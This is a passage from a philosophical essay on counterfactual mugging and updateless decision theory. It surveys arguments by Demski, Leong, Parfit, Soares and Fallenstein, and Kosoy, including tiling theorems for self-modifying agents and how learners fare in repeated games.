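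Parfit also questioned whether the benefits of accepting a theory of rationality can show that it is true. Gauthier had originally started from the standard view that you should do whatever you expect to be best for you, and argued that this view recommends adopting his theory instead. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory is false, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing.

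By 1994, Gauthier had a different argument. He denied that individual acts have a standard comparable to truth for beliefs, and said we should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves our aims. Parfit would answer that a useful theory can still be false. Even if Gauthier is right, his own test doesn't support paying Omega in the one-off case, because someone who has seen tails knows the resolution did her no good.

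The table applies each position to someone who was told about a one-off game in advance, resolved to pay, and then saw tails. Parfit's verdict on the toxin also comes from applying his argument.

| Position | Drink the toxin? | Pay Omega? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kavka | No | No |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier's earlier view | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier's view in 1994 | Yes | No, unless a wider policy covers it |
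| Bratman | No | No |
| Parfit | No | No |

### If you had no notice

In Nesov's original case, you have signed nothing, so there is no penalty for refusing. You have also made no resolution, so even a resolute chooser has no earlier decision to carry out. Nesov wrote that only "your ritual of cognition", meaning the way you reason about the choice, stands between Omega and your money.

Leong suggested that a real commitment might still be possible. Even if someone set up the game before you were born, you might have time to commit to paying in any such situation before you learnt about this one. Anyone who reads about counterfactual mugging could do this today. But the commitment would help only if Omega's prediction reflected it. If Omega had already made its prediction, a follower of CDT would again see no reason to commit.

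The value of such a commitment also depends on how likely you are to face one of these games. If the chance is one in a million, committing to pay is worth about half a cent, less than a contract would cost to draw up, though a resolution might cost nothing. One commenter under Nesov's post declined to commit either way because he expected to meet neither Omega nor a predictor who rewards people for refusing. Another replied that you need only commit to paying in exactly the situation Nesov describes, not to paying anyone who asks.

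Leong's suggestion may help people who have thought about the problem in advance. It doesn't help someone who first considers it when Omega asks for the money, because she has at most a hypothetical commitment.

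## Should you do what you would have committed to, if you never did?

Demski thinks you should. His argument concerns how anyone would want to make decisions, so it doesn't depend on a contract, a resolution or advance notice of Omega's game. It goes roughly like this:

1. People think about decision theory in advance, to help themselves choose well later.
2. Someone thinking in advance doesn't know how Omega's coin will land. For her, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
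3. She should therefore favour ways of making decisions that would lead her to pay.
4. A follower of CDT or EDT wants her future self to pay on tails, but she will refuse when the time comes. Her way of making decisions conflicts with itself.
5. If she could choose her future way of making decisions by what she expects now, she would choose an updateless one.
6. Having adopted it, she would not want to switch back when Omega asked for the money, because by then she would think paying was best.

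Demski stressed that favouring such procedures is a rule of thumb for judging procedures before you need them, not itself a commitment. More generally, he counts it against a procedure if its followers would like to bind themselves to one act but would do another if they hadn't bound themselves.

An ordinary change of plan doesn't involve this kind of conflict. In Demski's example, you set out for the grocery store, learn that it is closed and go home, as you would have agreed beforehand that you should. It would be odd to think you should go to the store even if it was closed, and then turn back on learning that it was. Demski thinks a follower of CDT does something similar with Omega. Beforehand, she thinks she should pay if the coin lands tails. When it does, she thinks she should not, although her desires are the same and her earlier judgement had already allowed for tails.

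Someone who refuses can argue that the two cases differ. Whether you should walk to a closed shop depends only on what happens if the shop is closed. The plan to pay on tails was good because it earned $10,000 on heads, even though it costs $100 on tails. Once heads is ruled out, the plan has lost its purpose. A refuser can foresee all this, wish she could bind herself, and still think both her judgements were right when she made them.

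Demski thinks someone can hold this view only with regret, because she must wish she could change herself. He also suspects that followers of CDT exaggerate how hard it would be to change, and thinks they could do it easily if they believed the other answer was right. Leong agrees that the conflict counts against a procedure but doesn't think it is decisive. He says it might persuade someone to give up $100, but perhaps not to let themselves be tortured.

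The conflict is even weaker for someone who didn't know about the game in advance. She never judged that she should pay on tails, so her refusal conflicts only with a judgement she would have made if she had known.

You might also object that the most useful way of thinking about decisions need not be the correct one. Demski replied that the point of thinking about decisions is to get what you want, so usefulness is the right test. He added that highly capable agents would, if necessary, change themselves to act as they would have committed to act, so anyone who wants to understand or imitate them should study a theory that recommends paying. If there is some other "right decision theory", he was curious about it but doubted it would make him lose interest in this one.

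He acknowledged that many parts of his argument fail for agents with limited time and computing power, and he had become pessimistic about theories like UDT for that reason. He still thought it was right to pay.

### What would you change yourself into?

The exchange also covered an argument by the LessWrong user cousin_it that decision theory should answer which procedure you would build into an AI. Leong accepted this for AIs but doubted that it carried over to humans, who can't commit themselves perfectly. Demski saw little difference, because thinking about good decisions in the abstract is much like designing a decision-maker. But Leong had also noted that someone could have set up the game before the AI was built. The same problem affects an agent that redesigns itself.

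Leong accepts that you should adopt an updateless procedure for games that have not begun, but he is asking about a game already under way. Work by Soares and Fallenstein suggests that the distinction matters. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they asked what a follower of CDT would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure. In their example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

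The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. An agent that follows CDT rewrites itself at time 1 to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it doesn't rewrite itself at time 3, even though its goal is the same, because rewriting itself can no longer cause its copy to change.

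Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time *t*, a follower of CDT would change itself into an agent that always does what would have been best according to the causal effects as seen from *t*. The new agent does well in every problem like Newcomb's that begins after *t*, but still does badly in those that began before *t*.

They think this is a serious defect, and illustrate it with a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An AI that follows CDT won't rewrite itself, because the blackmailer bases his prediction on the original code, which nothing the AI does now can affect. In one version, the AI would even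 pay $49 million to avoid the change.

The result with Omega also depends on when the agent reconsiders how it makes decisions. The table below applies the same reasoning to a one-off game in which the agent cares only about money and Omega foresees any change the agent will make.

| When the agent reconsiders | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Omega's prediction | Becomes an agent that pays | Becomes an agent that pays |
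| After the prediction, before hearing the result | Remains an agent that refuses | Becomes an agent that pays |
| After hearing tails | Remains an agent that refuses | Remains an agent that refuses |

In the middle row, the two theories disagree for the same reason that they disagree about signing a contract after Omega's prediction.

Demski claimed that a follower of CDT or EDT who chose a procedure by her present expectations would arrive at UDT. The table shows that this claim is too strong. The person in Nesov's story first considers the question after hearing that the coin came up tails. By her present expectations, the best procedure to adopt would pay in any future counterfactual mugging and refuse in this one. Demski's wording allows for this exception, because he said his argument favours paying except in some finite set of cases that you already know about when you consider the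 question. The request she faces is one of those cases.

### Who is arguing in a circle?

Leong and Demski each accused the other of assuming what he had to prove. According to Leong, Demski argues that outcomes that didn't happen should count in your decision because people who count them do better on average. Leong objected that this average includes the outcomes that didn't happen, so you have no reason to care about it unless you already think they count.

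This is a fair objection to the claim, by itself, that paying does better on average. That average includes half of the $10,000, so citing it doesn't show someone who has seen tails why the $10,000 should matter.

Demski replied that this was not his argument. He, Leong and their readers were thinking about the problem ahead of time, and no coin had landed for them. They could give heads and tails equal weight simply because they did not know which would happen. Even someone who starts out updateful would calculate this way and conclude that she should behave updatelessly in future. Demski added that you can't consider tails in isolation, because an Omega who asks for $100 out of the blue poses a different problem.

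Leong answered that the problem requires heads to have been possible, but that this doesn't make heads relevant once you know it didn't happen. He also didn't dispute the conclusion about the future, but he wanted a reason that would apply to someone who had no time to prepare. For this, Demski relied on his view that the role of decision theory is to guide later choices, which Leong called an attempt at "proof-by-definition". People do nearly always think about a decision before they make it, but they can do that while Omega waits. Saying that they should think as though they were not yet in the situation is a further claim.

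Demski had said that people do decision theory to prepare for later choices. He called this a fact about the world, and he thought that relying on it kept his argument from being circular. He had also conceded that if people generally did decision theory to settle the choice in front of them, his argument would make no sense and Leong's would. This matters because someone surprised by Omega is trying to settle the choice in front of her. Demski treats her story as an exercise in which you imagine a person who has not thought ahead, see which ways of thinking get good results across the whole imagined situation, and learn from that. A reader can sensibly use the story this way, but that doesn't give the person in it a reason to pay.

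Demski in turn accused Leong of repeatedly appealing to the updateful view to defend it. He argued that knowing you are not in the world where the coin landed heads matters only if you already think you should choose based on the known outcome. He compared this to a follower of EDT who asks which procedure will give the best results in each future situation, judged by what she will know at the time. She will conclude that EDT does, because that is how EDT already judges acts. Followers of any theory could justify their theory this way.

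Leong admitted that he had no argument from first principles for looking only at what actually happened. He had taken it as the default because he thought an average person would start there. Demski thought that average people also care about duty, honour and consistency, which have some of the same effects as being updateless. But he agreed that the updateful view is a natural starting point, especially for someone trained in economics or Bayesian decision theory. Leong pointed out that the argument has to persuade people who are not already updateless, a group that had included him until recently.

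Some of Demski's steps are not circular. You can work out in advance that paying is worth $4,950, and want to become someone who pays, without giving any weight to an outcome you know didn't happen. The argument becomes circular when it uses that $4,950 as a reason for someone who has seen tails to count heads. It is equally circular to tell a supporter of UDT that heads can't count because it didn't happen. But Demski wants to change the mind of someone who starts out updateful, so he needs a premise that she would accept after seeing tails. Leong only has to show that Demski hasn't supplied one.

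### Can precommitment or information supply the missing premise?

Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments that might help, both about the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where you can see the $1 million before you choose.

Their argument from precommitment is that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they had advance notice. If it is rational to bind yourself to do something, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. The predictor responds to what you would do, so you can get the benefit without the foresight and expense of a real commitment.

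The benefit is large. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the average winnings with and without a commitment when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who always takes both boxes usually finds the second one empty:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Someone who has bound herself to leave the $1,000 whenever the second box is full, and takes it otherwise, does far better:

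0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

A person who never had the chance to commit, and simply acts as though she had, also averages $990,010.

Parfit would reject the principle behind this argument, since he thought it could be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it. In the transparent boxes, the results give the principle some support, because nearly all the people who follow it are standing in front of $1 million. But among people who have lost Omega's toss, those who follow it are poorer than those who don't. The dispute is over whether to count the people who saw heads as well.

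Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT doesn't, because its followers would abandon it for future dilemmas but keep using it in any that had already begun. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses. Burgess and Joyce could answer, as Leong did to Demski, that deciding how to use a word doesn't settle what to do.

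The argument from the value of information starts from the common economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, since she can disregard it if it is useless or misleading. A follower of EDT violates this principle whenever she would pay to avoid learning something. A follower of FDT has no need to avoid it, because whatever she learns, she acts as she would have committed herself to act beforehand.

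But the follower of EDT loses out because Omega predicts how she will use the information. If Omega rewarded people on heads without predicting anything, hearing the result would not harm her. The principle is most convincing when information affects only your own choice, but in Omega's game, how you would respond to the information also affects what you are offered. A refuser can therefore accept the principle in ordinary cases and deny that it applies here.

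The blindfold is another way to bind yourself, so the two arguments are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both get their force from a third, the argument from utility, that followers of FDT can expect to get more of what they want. In Omega's game, this is true only if the expected value is calculated before the toss. So neither argument gives someone who has seen tails a separate reason to go back to that calculation.

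### Choosing a rule and setting aside what you know

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs that make it clearer what you do when you act on a hypothetical commitment. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their effects. A mechanised graph adds a second item for each variable, representing whatever determines how that variable behaves. For a decision, this item is the decision rule, which fixes what the agent does in response to each thing she might observe, and an accurate predictor responds to this rule.

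You can then ask two separate questions about how an agent calculates expected utility. Does she compare acts or rules? And does she take what she has observed as given? A follower of CDT compares acts and takes the observation as given, while a follower of FDT compares rules and does not:

CDT: E[*U* | do(act), observation]

FDT: E[*U* | do(rule)]

Here E[*U*] is expected utility, and "do" means the agent imagines setting the act or rule directly and works out what would follow. MacDermott and colleagues say that you must both compare rules and stop conditioning on your observation to act as you would ideally have committed to act.

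Omega's game shows why one change is not enough. The table below gives the value of paying and of refusing under each combination. In the third row, *q* is the probability that Omega predicts you would pay, and a single act cannot affect *q*.

| What you compare | Tails taken as given? | Pay | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts | Yes | −$100 | $0 |
| Rules | Yes | −$100 | $0 |
| Acts | No | $5,000*q* − $50 | $5,000*q* |
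| Rules | No | $4,950 | $0 |

Paying is better only in the last row. If you compare rules but take tails as given, the rule "pay on tails" costs you $100, just as the act of paying does. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which comparing rules rather than acts makes a difference if you still condition on what you have seen, so they prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

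They also distinguish being updateless from FDT's unusual view of causation, on which changing your decision changes the output of the same reasoning wherever it occurs. They describe evidential, causal and functional theories, each with an updateful and an updateless version. In the transparent Newcomb problem, all three updateless versions recommend taking one box, and all three updateful versions recommend taking both. So you could accept FDT's account of how your decision is connected to Omega's prediction and still refuse to pay, if you took tails as given.

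The analysis also affects Demski's appeal to what you would have committed to before the toss. In this problem, that appeal amounts to comparing rules without using the result. A refuser objects to that comparison, so you can't answer her by restating it as the claim that you would have committed to paying.

### An agent that never wants to change itself

Demski returned to self-endorsement more formally in *Understanding Trust*, written with Hsia and Rapoport (2025). They study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time. They regard tiling as a strict test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

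They examine two versions of UDT. In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, an agent chooses the best response to its current observation. In his revision, UDT 1.1, it chooses a whole policy at once. The difference matters if an agent is asked to press a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and is then told that this is the second time and asked again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent may press red if it expects its other choice to be red. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

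Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1. Some policies include self-modifying actions, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to certain observations. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. For a policy π, the effective policy eff(π) replaces each self-modifying action with its imitation and specifies the responses that the action would have forced. It therefore produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

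The theorem depends on an assumption called Policy Fairness, which is that the value of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(*u* | π₁) = E(*u* | π₂)

Here *u* is the agent's utility, and the agent calculates the expected value from its prior. Theorem 1 states that, under this assumption, an agent following UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

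1. Take any self-modifying policy, πₘ.
2. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ).
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, some policy without self-modification is just as good.

In Omega's game, an agent could rewire itself in the morning so that it will pay on tails. It could also just pretend to rewire itself and still pay on tails. Omega would predict payment in both cases, so both policies are worth $4,950, and the agent gains nothing by really changing itself.

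Policy Fairness excludes an Omega that rewards only people whose brains have been rewired. Demski and colleagues think any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for running on a particular kind of processor. Nesov's Omega satisfies the assumption because it cares only about whether you would pay.

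Demski and colleagues call their result "not very satisfying". An agent following UDT 1.1 decides everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self to make a new decision. No realistic agent could plan its response to every possible situation in this way. Demski and colleagues prove similar theorems for UDT 1.0, where the agent decides case by case, but these need stronger assumptions. One theorem assumes that the agent's separate choices don't work against each other, as they can with the two buttons. Another allows the agent not to know which acts it will later choose, but requires it to estimate their value at least as highly as it would if it knew.

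Theorem 1 supports the last step of Demski's original argument. Someone who already follows UDT 1.1 will not want to become updateful when Omega asks her for $100. But it doesn't follow that an updateful person who has seen tails should pay.

The proof does not require the agent to use the probabilities it had before the toss. An agent could instead hear tails, choose a complete policy using the probabilities it has at that moment, and never revise it. If the problem is fair, the same four steps show that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself. It would refuse Omega's present request, but it would pay on tails in any later game whose coin had not yet landed when it chose its policy. An agent can therefore pass the test of self-endorsement by choosing a policy once and keeping it, even if it chooses after the toss.

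Even an ordinary follower of CDT or EDT does not want to change herself if she meets Omega once, without warning, and has already learned that the coin landed tails. Becoming someone who pays would cost her $100, and she has no later games in which to earn it back. She would have wanted to change earlier if she had known about the game, but in Nesov's story she did not.

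## Is it acceptable to refuse a finite number of times?

Demski never claimed that an agent must pay every time. He told Leong that no agent reasons perfectly from the start, so any agent will make some mistakes at first. If an agent refuses Omega a few times and then settles on paying, he would not call the early refusals rational or irrational, because they depend on its starting beliefs. How it handles a single request is "kind of its own business". Leaving aside requests whose outcome the agent knew in advance, he was sure only that it should not refuse forever. Refusing for a very long time also seemed bad to him, even if the agent eventually started to pay.

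Demski had ordinary learning in mind. If you keep seeing the same thing happen, you come to expect it, but it isn't irrational to hedge for a while first. An agent that refuses ten times and then always pays looks, from outside, like one that made ten mistakes and learned from them. He admitted the comparison was a little strained.

Leong replied that this sounds very much like permission for someone asked only once to keep the money. Demski accepted this, but added that any behaviour is reasonable in a pure one-off case, because the agent has had no chance to learn.

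### What do early refusals cost?

Neither of them put figures on the claim, but they are easy to work out. Suppose you will play *N* separate games, each with its own toss and its own prediction. You would refuse in the first *k* games and pay in the rest. Before the toss, a game in which you would refuse is worth nothing and any other game is worth $4,950, so the average value of a game is:

$4,950 × (1 − *k*/*N*)

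| Games played (*N*) | Games in which you would refuse (*k*) | Average value of a game | Total given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $4,900.50 | $49,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $0 | $4,950,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $0 | $49,500 |
| 1 | 1 | $0 | $4,950 |

Someone who refuses in ten games gives up $49,500 in expected winnings, which is 1% of her total if she plays 1,000 games and all of it if she plays only ten. If the games never end, no fixed number of refusals affects the long-run average, which still approaches $4,950 per game, so it makes sense to forgive a finite number of mistakes.

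However, a long-run average can't show whether any particular refusal was a mistake. Each refusal lowers your expected winnings, as judged before the toss, by $4,950, whether you refuse once or a million times. Judging by the average also permits more refusals than Demski does. Suppose you refuse in every game whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). In a million games you refuse 1,000 times and average $4,945.05. You never stop refusing, yet your average still approaches $4,950. To rule this out, you have to look at the total shortfall from the best policy, which learning theorists call regret. Your regret stays finite if you refuse a finite number of times, but it grows without limit if you refuse at every square number.

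Early refusals also matter more to someone who cares less about later games. Refusing in the first ten games of an endless series gives up 9.6% of the total value if each game counts 99% as much as the one before it, and 99.9% if each counts half as much.

Taken literally, Demski's rule never forbids a mortal agent from refusing. A person who meets Omega 1,000 times in her life and refuses every time has still refused only a finite number of times, so Leong's retort applies to her too. His unease about very long runs of refusal suggests that he wanted some limit on the share of games refused or on the total loss. Someone who is asked only once and refuses does as badly as possible by share, because she has refused every game, but she loses less in total than someone who refuses twice and then pays 998 times.

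### Has she really had no chance to learn?

Demski's verdict on the one-off case comes from his wider view that, in any thought experiment, you have to ask how the agent came to be in the situation described. Agents don't appear from nowhere, face a single decision and disappear. Evolution or a designer shapes them first, and he sees no difference in principle between that shaping and thinking ahead. He had made a similar complaint about the smoking lesion problem, because he doesn't think an agent could find itself in the usual version of it. He would rather start with an agent that can learn that it faces a given problem, and only then ask what it should do if the problem arises once.

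Leong answered that you can learn about a situation without having been in it, by watching other people face it or hearing about it from someone who has proved trustworthy. Demski had already said that an agent could know enough about the world to be confident it was in a counterfactual mugging without having been in one before.

The person in Nesov's story knows that Omega is honest and predicts well, that the coin was fair, and what each outcome pays. His permission, "anything is reasonable", doesn't cover her if it applies only to an agent that has not yet learned. Such a blank agent could just as reasonably hand $100 to anyone who asked. So Leong can't use the permission to defend her refusal, but since her situation has no long run, Demski can't use the long-run standard to condemn it either.

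Early refusals are easiest to defend when the agent still has some fact to learn. Suppose you are unsure whether Omega honours the deal, and give this a probability of *h*. Suppose also that a fraudulent Omega would pay one winner in ten for show, whatever that winner would have done on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying then beats a policy of refusing by:

$5,000*h* − $50

If *h* is 0.5%, paying is worse by $25 a game on average, so you should refuse even by the before-the-toss standard. Suppose you then watch a stranger who always pays Omega collect $10,000 on heads. By Bayes's rule, *h* rises to about 4.8%, and paying is now better by about $189 a game. You would be right to refuse at first and to pay later. How many times you refused would depend on your starting beliefs, as Demski said.

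Leong's example doesn't allow for this kind of learning. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and reliable, and Leong wants the person in the example to have whatever information the problem requires, so she isn't waiting for evidence about Omega. She doubts that money she could have won on heads matters after tails, and watching other people win it wouldn't remove that doubt.

### Satan's apple

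Philosophers have studied other cases in which any finite number of steps is harmless but an infinite number is disastrous. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case set in the Garden of Eden. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple.

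Satan points out that Eve is better off taking piece 1, whatever else she takes. If she takes finitely many other pieces, she gets more apple and still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she can reject Satan's reasoning and should choose some large finite number. No number is best, because one more piece would always be better. If she chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece has no influence on what she takes later, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They write that people like Eve lose out "not for their irrationality,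 but for their inability to self bind".

They reject any rule of rationality that condemns a series of choices without condemning at least one choice in it. Demski's claim seems to depend on such a rule, since he allows any single refusal but not an endless series of them. If they are right, either some particular refusal is wrong or refusing forever is acceptable. They cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker for an opposing analysis, in which a whole series can be irrational even though no choice in it is.

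Another of their examples suggests a better way to read Demski. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. He says "0" every time and gets nothing. If Fred could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't have formed such an intention, he made no mistake.

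An agent that will meet Omega repeatedly is in a similar position. Its mistake could be that it failed, before the next toss, to adopt a policy of paying, which would have been worth $4,950 a game, rather than any one refusal. Arntzenius and colleagues could accept that criticism, because it concerns a particular failure at a particular time. But a person who first hears of Omega after her only toss never had a chance to adopt the policy beforehand.

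The comparison with the apple fails in other ways too. Eve's pieces do her no harm until there are infinitely many of them, whereas each refusal, judged before the toss, costs $4,950 in expectation, so ten are ten times as bad as one. Eve also has no best number of pieces, but for a player who judges by value before the toss, the best number of refusals is zero. The cases are most alike after the toss, when each refusal saves $100, much as each piece gives Eve more apple. Even then, refusing forever brings no sudden penalty, and the player just never collects anything on heads.

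### Keeping the money and reforming afterwards

In 2009 a commenter under Nesov's post proposed a way to refuse exactly once. The commenter argued that the best plan before the toss is to commit to being trustworthy, but that after the coin lands tails, it is to keep the $100 and then become trustworthy, provided you expect enough similar offers to make that worthwhile. The commenter saw no puzzle in this, because the best plan changes as you learn more.

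The commenter illustrated this by turning each moment into a programming task in which you submit a program that prints 0 or 1. In one version, printing 1 loses you $100. In the other, printing 1 gives you an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $100. Printing 0 does nothing in either. You should obviously print 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, and the commenter thought it was a mistake to look for one program that was best in both.

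If you judge choices by their expected value after the toss, it is hard to do better than the proposal. Suppose the coin has just landed tails in the first of 100 games, and Omega makes each prediction shortly before the toss. The table shows your expected winnings from that point on.

| What you do | This game | The other 99 games | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay now and always | −$100 | $490,050 | $489,950 |
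| Keep the money, then reform | $0 | $490,050 | $490,050 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you refuse now and start paying later, you end up with exactly $100 more than if you pay now. Before the first toss, though, someone who plans to do this has an expected payoff $4,950 lower than someone who always pays, because Omega foresees the first refusal and gives her nothing if that coin lands heads.

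A commenter in the thread replied that people can't rewrite themselves so easily, and that Nesov had specified no further encounters. The commenter added that anything you could decide after seeing tails, you could have decided earlier as an instruction for that case. In a sense, you are already running such an instruction, even if you never deliberately chose it. This describes well what Omega predicts, but it doesn't show that "keep the money this time" is a bad instruction to follow on tails.

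A bigger problem for a human being is making the reform last. If the coin lands tails again in the second game, the reasoning that justified keeping the money in the first game still applies, and you could keep it once more and reform after that. An agent that can rewrite its own code will do so between the games, when the change is worth $4,950 a game. A person who can only resolve to be different faces Kavka's difficulty each time, so she may plan to refuse once and end up refusing every time.

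### Would repeated games give you a reason to pay?

Yudkowsky suggests that people would pay an Omega who makes such offers all the time. Whether this holds depends on whether Omega goes by reputation, meaning what you did before, or predicts what you would do in the present game, as Nesov's Omega does.

Suppose first that Omega rewards you on heads if you paid the last time it asked. The coin has landed tails, and there will certainly be one more game. If you pay, you lose $100 now and have an even chance of $10,000 next time, so you gain $4,900 on average. If another game is uncertain, paying is still worthwhile as long as the probability of one is above 2%. Followers of all four decision theories would pay, because this is an ordinary investment.

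If Omega predicts your choice in the present game, paying today helps you tomorrow only if it changes what you would do tomorrow. It might, because someone who pays once may find it easier to pay again. A self-interested person could then pay to build the habit. But if she is sure that her later choices will be the same either way, she has no more reason to pay in the tenth game than in a one-off game.

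In a later LessWrong thread, one participant preferred the older story of the beggars and the gods to Nesov's version, because when you meet a beggar you can tell yourself that your losses will average out against greater wins, so you still have a motive to give. Another participant objected that the series must end some day. At some point another game will be too unlikely to justify paying, so you will refuse, and Omega will know this. Then you have no incentive to pay in the game before it either, since you can't fool Omega about what you will do later. The same reasoning removes the incentive from every earlier game. The first participant replied that he wouldn't trust himself to estimate the odds of another game, so this reasoning wouldn't stop him from paying. He still thought that people need some external motive once a particular coin has landed tails.

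The objection works only if Omega predicts your choices. If Omega instead goes by your past choices, you will refuse in the last game, but you still have reason to pay in the one before, because that payment can earn you $10,000 in the last game. The reasoning also doesn't affect someone who chooses a policy for the whole series by its expected value before the coin tosses. She plans to pay in every game, including the last, and expects $4,950 from each.

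### What would a learner record?

Suppose a learner doesn't reason about Omega at all and just tries things to see what pays. Let it pay on tails with probability *q*, and let Omega reward it on heads with the same probability. With *q* at one half, 1,000 games would typically go like this:

| What happened | Number of games | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tails, and the learner paid | 250 | −$100 |
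| Tails, and the learner kept the money | 250 | $0 |
| Heads, with nothing to decide | 500 | $5,000 |

A learner that scores each act by what follows it will score keeping the money above paying, so it will lower *q*, its probability of paying. By the time *q* has fallen to 0.1, its average winnings on heads will have fallen from $5,000 to $1,000. But it does nothing on heads, so it has no act to connect with the loss. It will keep lowering *q* until it never pays, and so never wins anything on heads.

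A learner that compares whole policies gets the opposite result. The average value of a game is:

0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − 0.5 × *q* × $100 = $4,950*q*

This rises with *q*, so the learner does best by always paying. It could discover this by trying each policy for 100 games, since always paying would bring in about $495,000 and never paying would bring in nothing.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, argues that almost any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take one box if Newcomb's problem is repeated. Such an algorithm adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, and it receives a million dollars whenever it takes one box but only $1,000 when it takes both. It infers causes from correlations, so unlike a follower of CDT, it treats its choice as though it caused the contents of the box. But she says ordinary reinforcement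 learning fails in repeated counterfactual muggings.

Whether experience teaches people to pay therefore depends on whether they score acts or policies. Learning by comparing policies has one advantage over Demski's original argument. The learner doesn't have to care about rewards she knows she will never get, because in a long series she actually collects $10,000 on about half the tosses. Someone who values only actual money has a good reason to want to learn this way if she will meet Omega often.

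### Planning for the worst

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning meant to succeed where ordinary reinforcement learning fails. Kosoy explained it to Daniel Filan on his podcast, AXRP. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers a range of hypotheses, each of which assigns a definite probability to everything that might happen. Kosoy thinks this is unrealistic when the world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can hold, and especially when the world contains something that can predict the agent, since the agent can't also predict the predictor.

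In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless string of bits, and a hypothesis might specify every second bit while leaving the others unspecified. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. It can hold several hypotheses at once and learn from experience which fit the world.

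The agent first leaves Omega's prediction completely open, then assumes that it will receive infinite utility if it ever proves a prediction wrong. Experience never contradicts this assumption, absurd as it sounds, because Omega's predictions are never wrong. The table shows the method applied to Nesov's game before the toss.

| Policy | If Omega predicted payment | If Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
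| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

An agent that prepares for the worst never counts on Omega being wrong, so it compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. Kosoy said on AXRP that the infinite reward for a wrong prediction was at first an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found that they could get the same effect by representing a wrong prediction as an impossible event, with an empty set of probability distributions.

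The agent also has to keep to this policy after seeing tails. If it simply discards heads, its worst case is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it refuses. Kosoy called counterfactual mugging the perfect example of this problem. Her solution is to have the agent carry two extra numbers when it learns something. One is the probability that its present situation had in advance, and the other is a constant recording what it could expect in the situations that didn't arise. On tails, an agent that would pay has a probability of 0.5 and a constant of $5,000:

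0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

For an agent that would refuse, the constant is zero and so is the total. The agent therefore still prefers to pay.

This is a precise account of how an agent could act updatelessly while still taking in new information, but it isn't an independent argument for doing so. Kosoy and Appel added the constant so that the agent's later choices would agree with its original policy, and the $5,000 is the money that a refuser says no longer matters.

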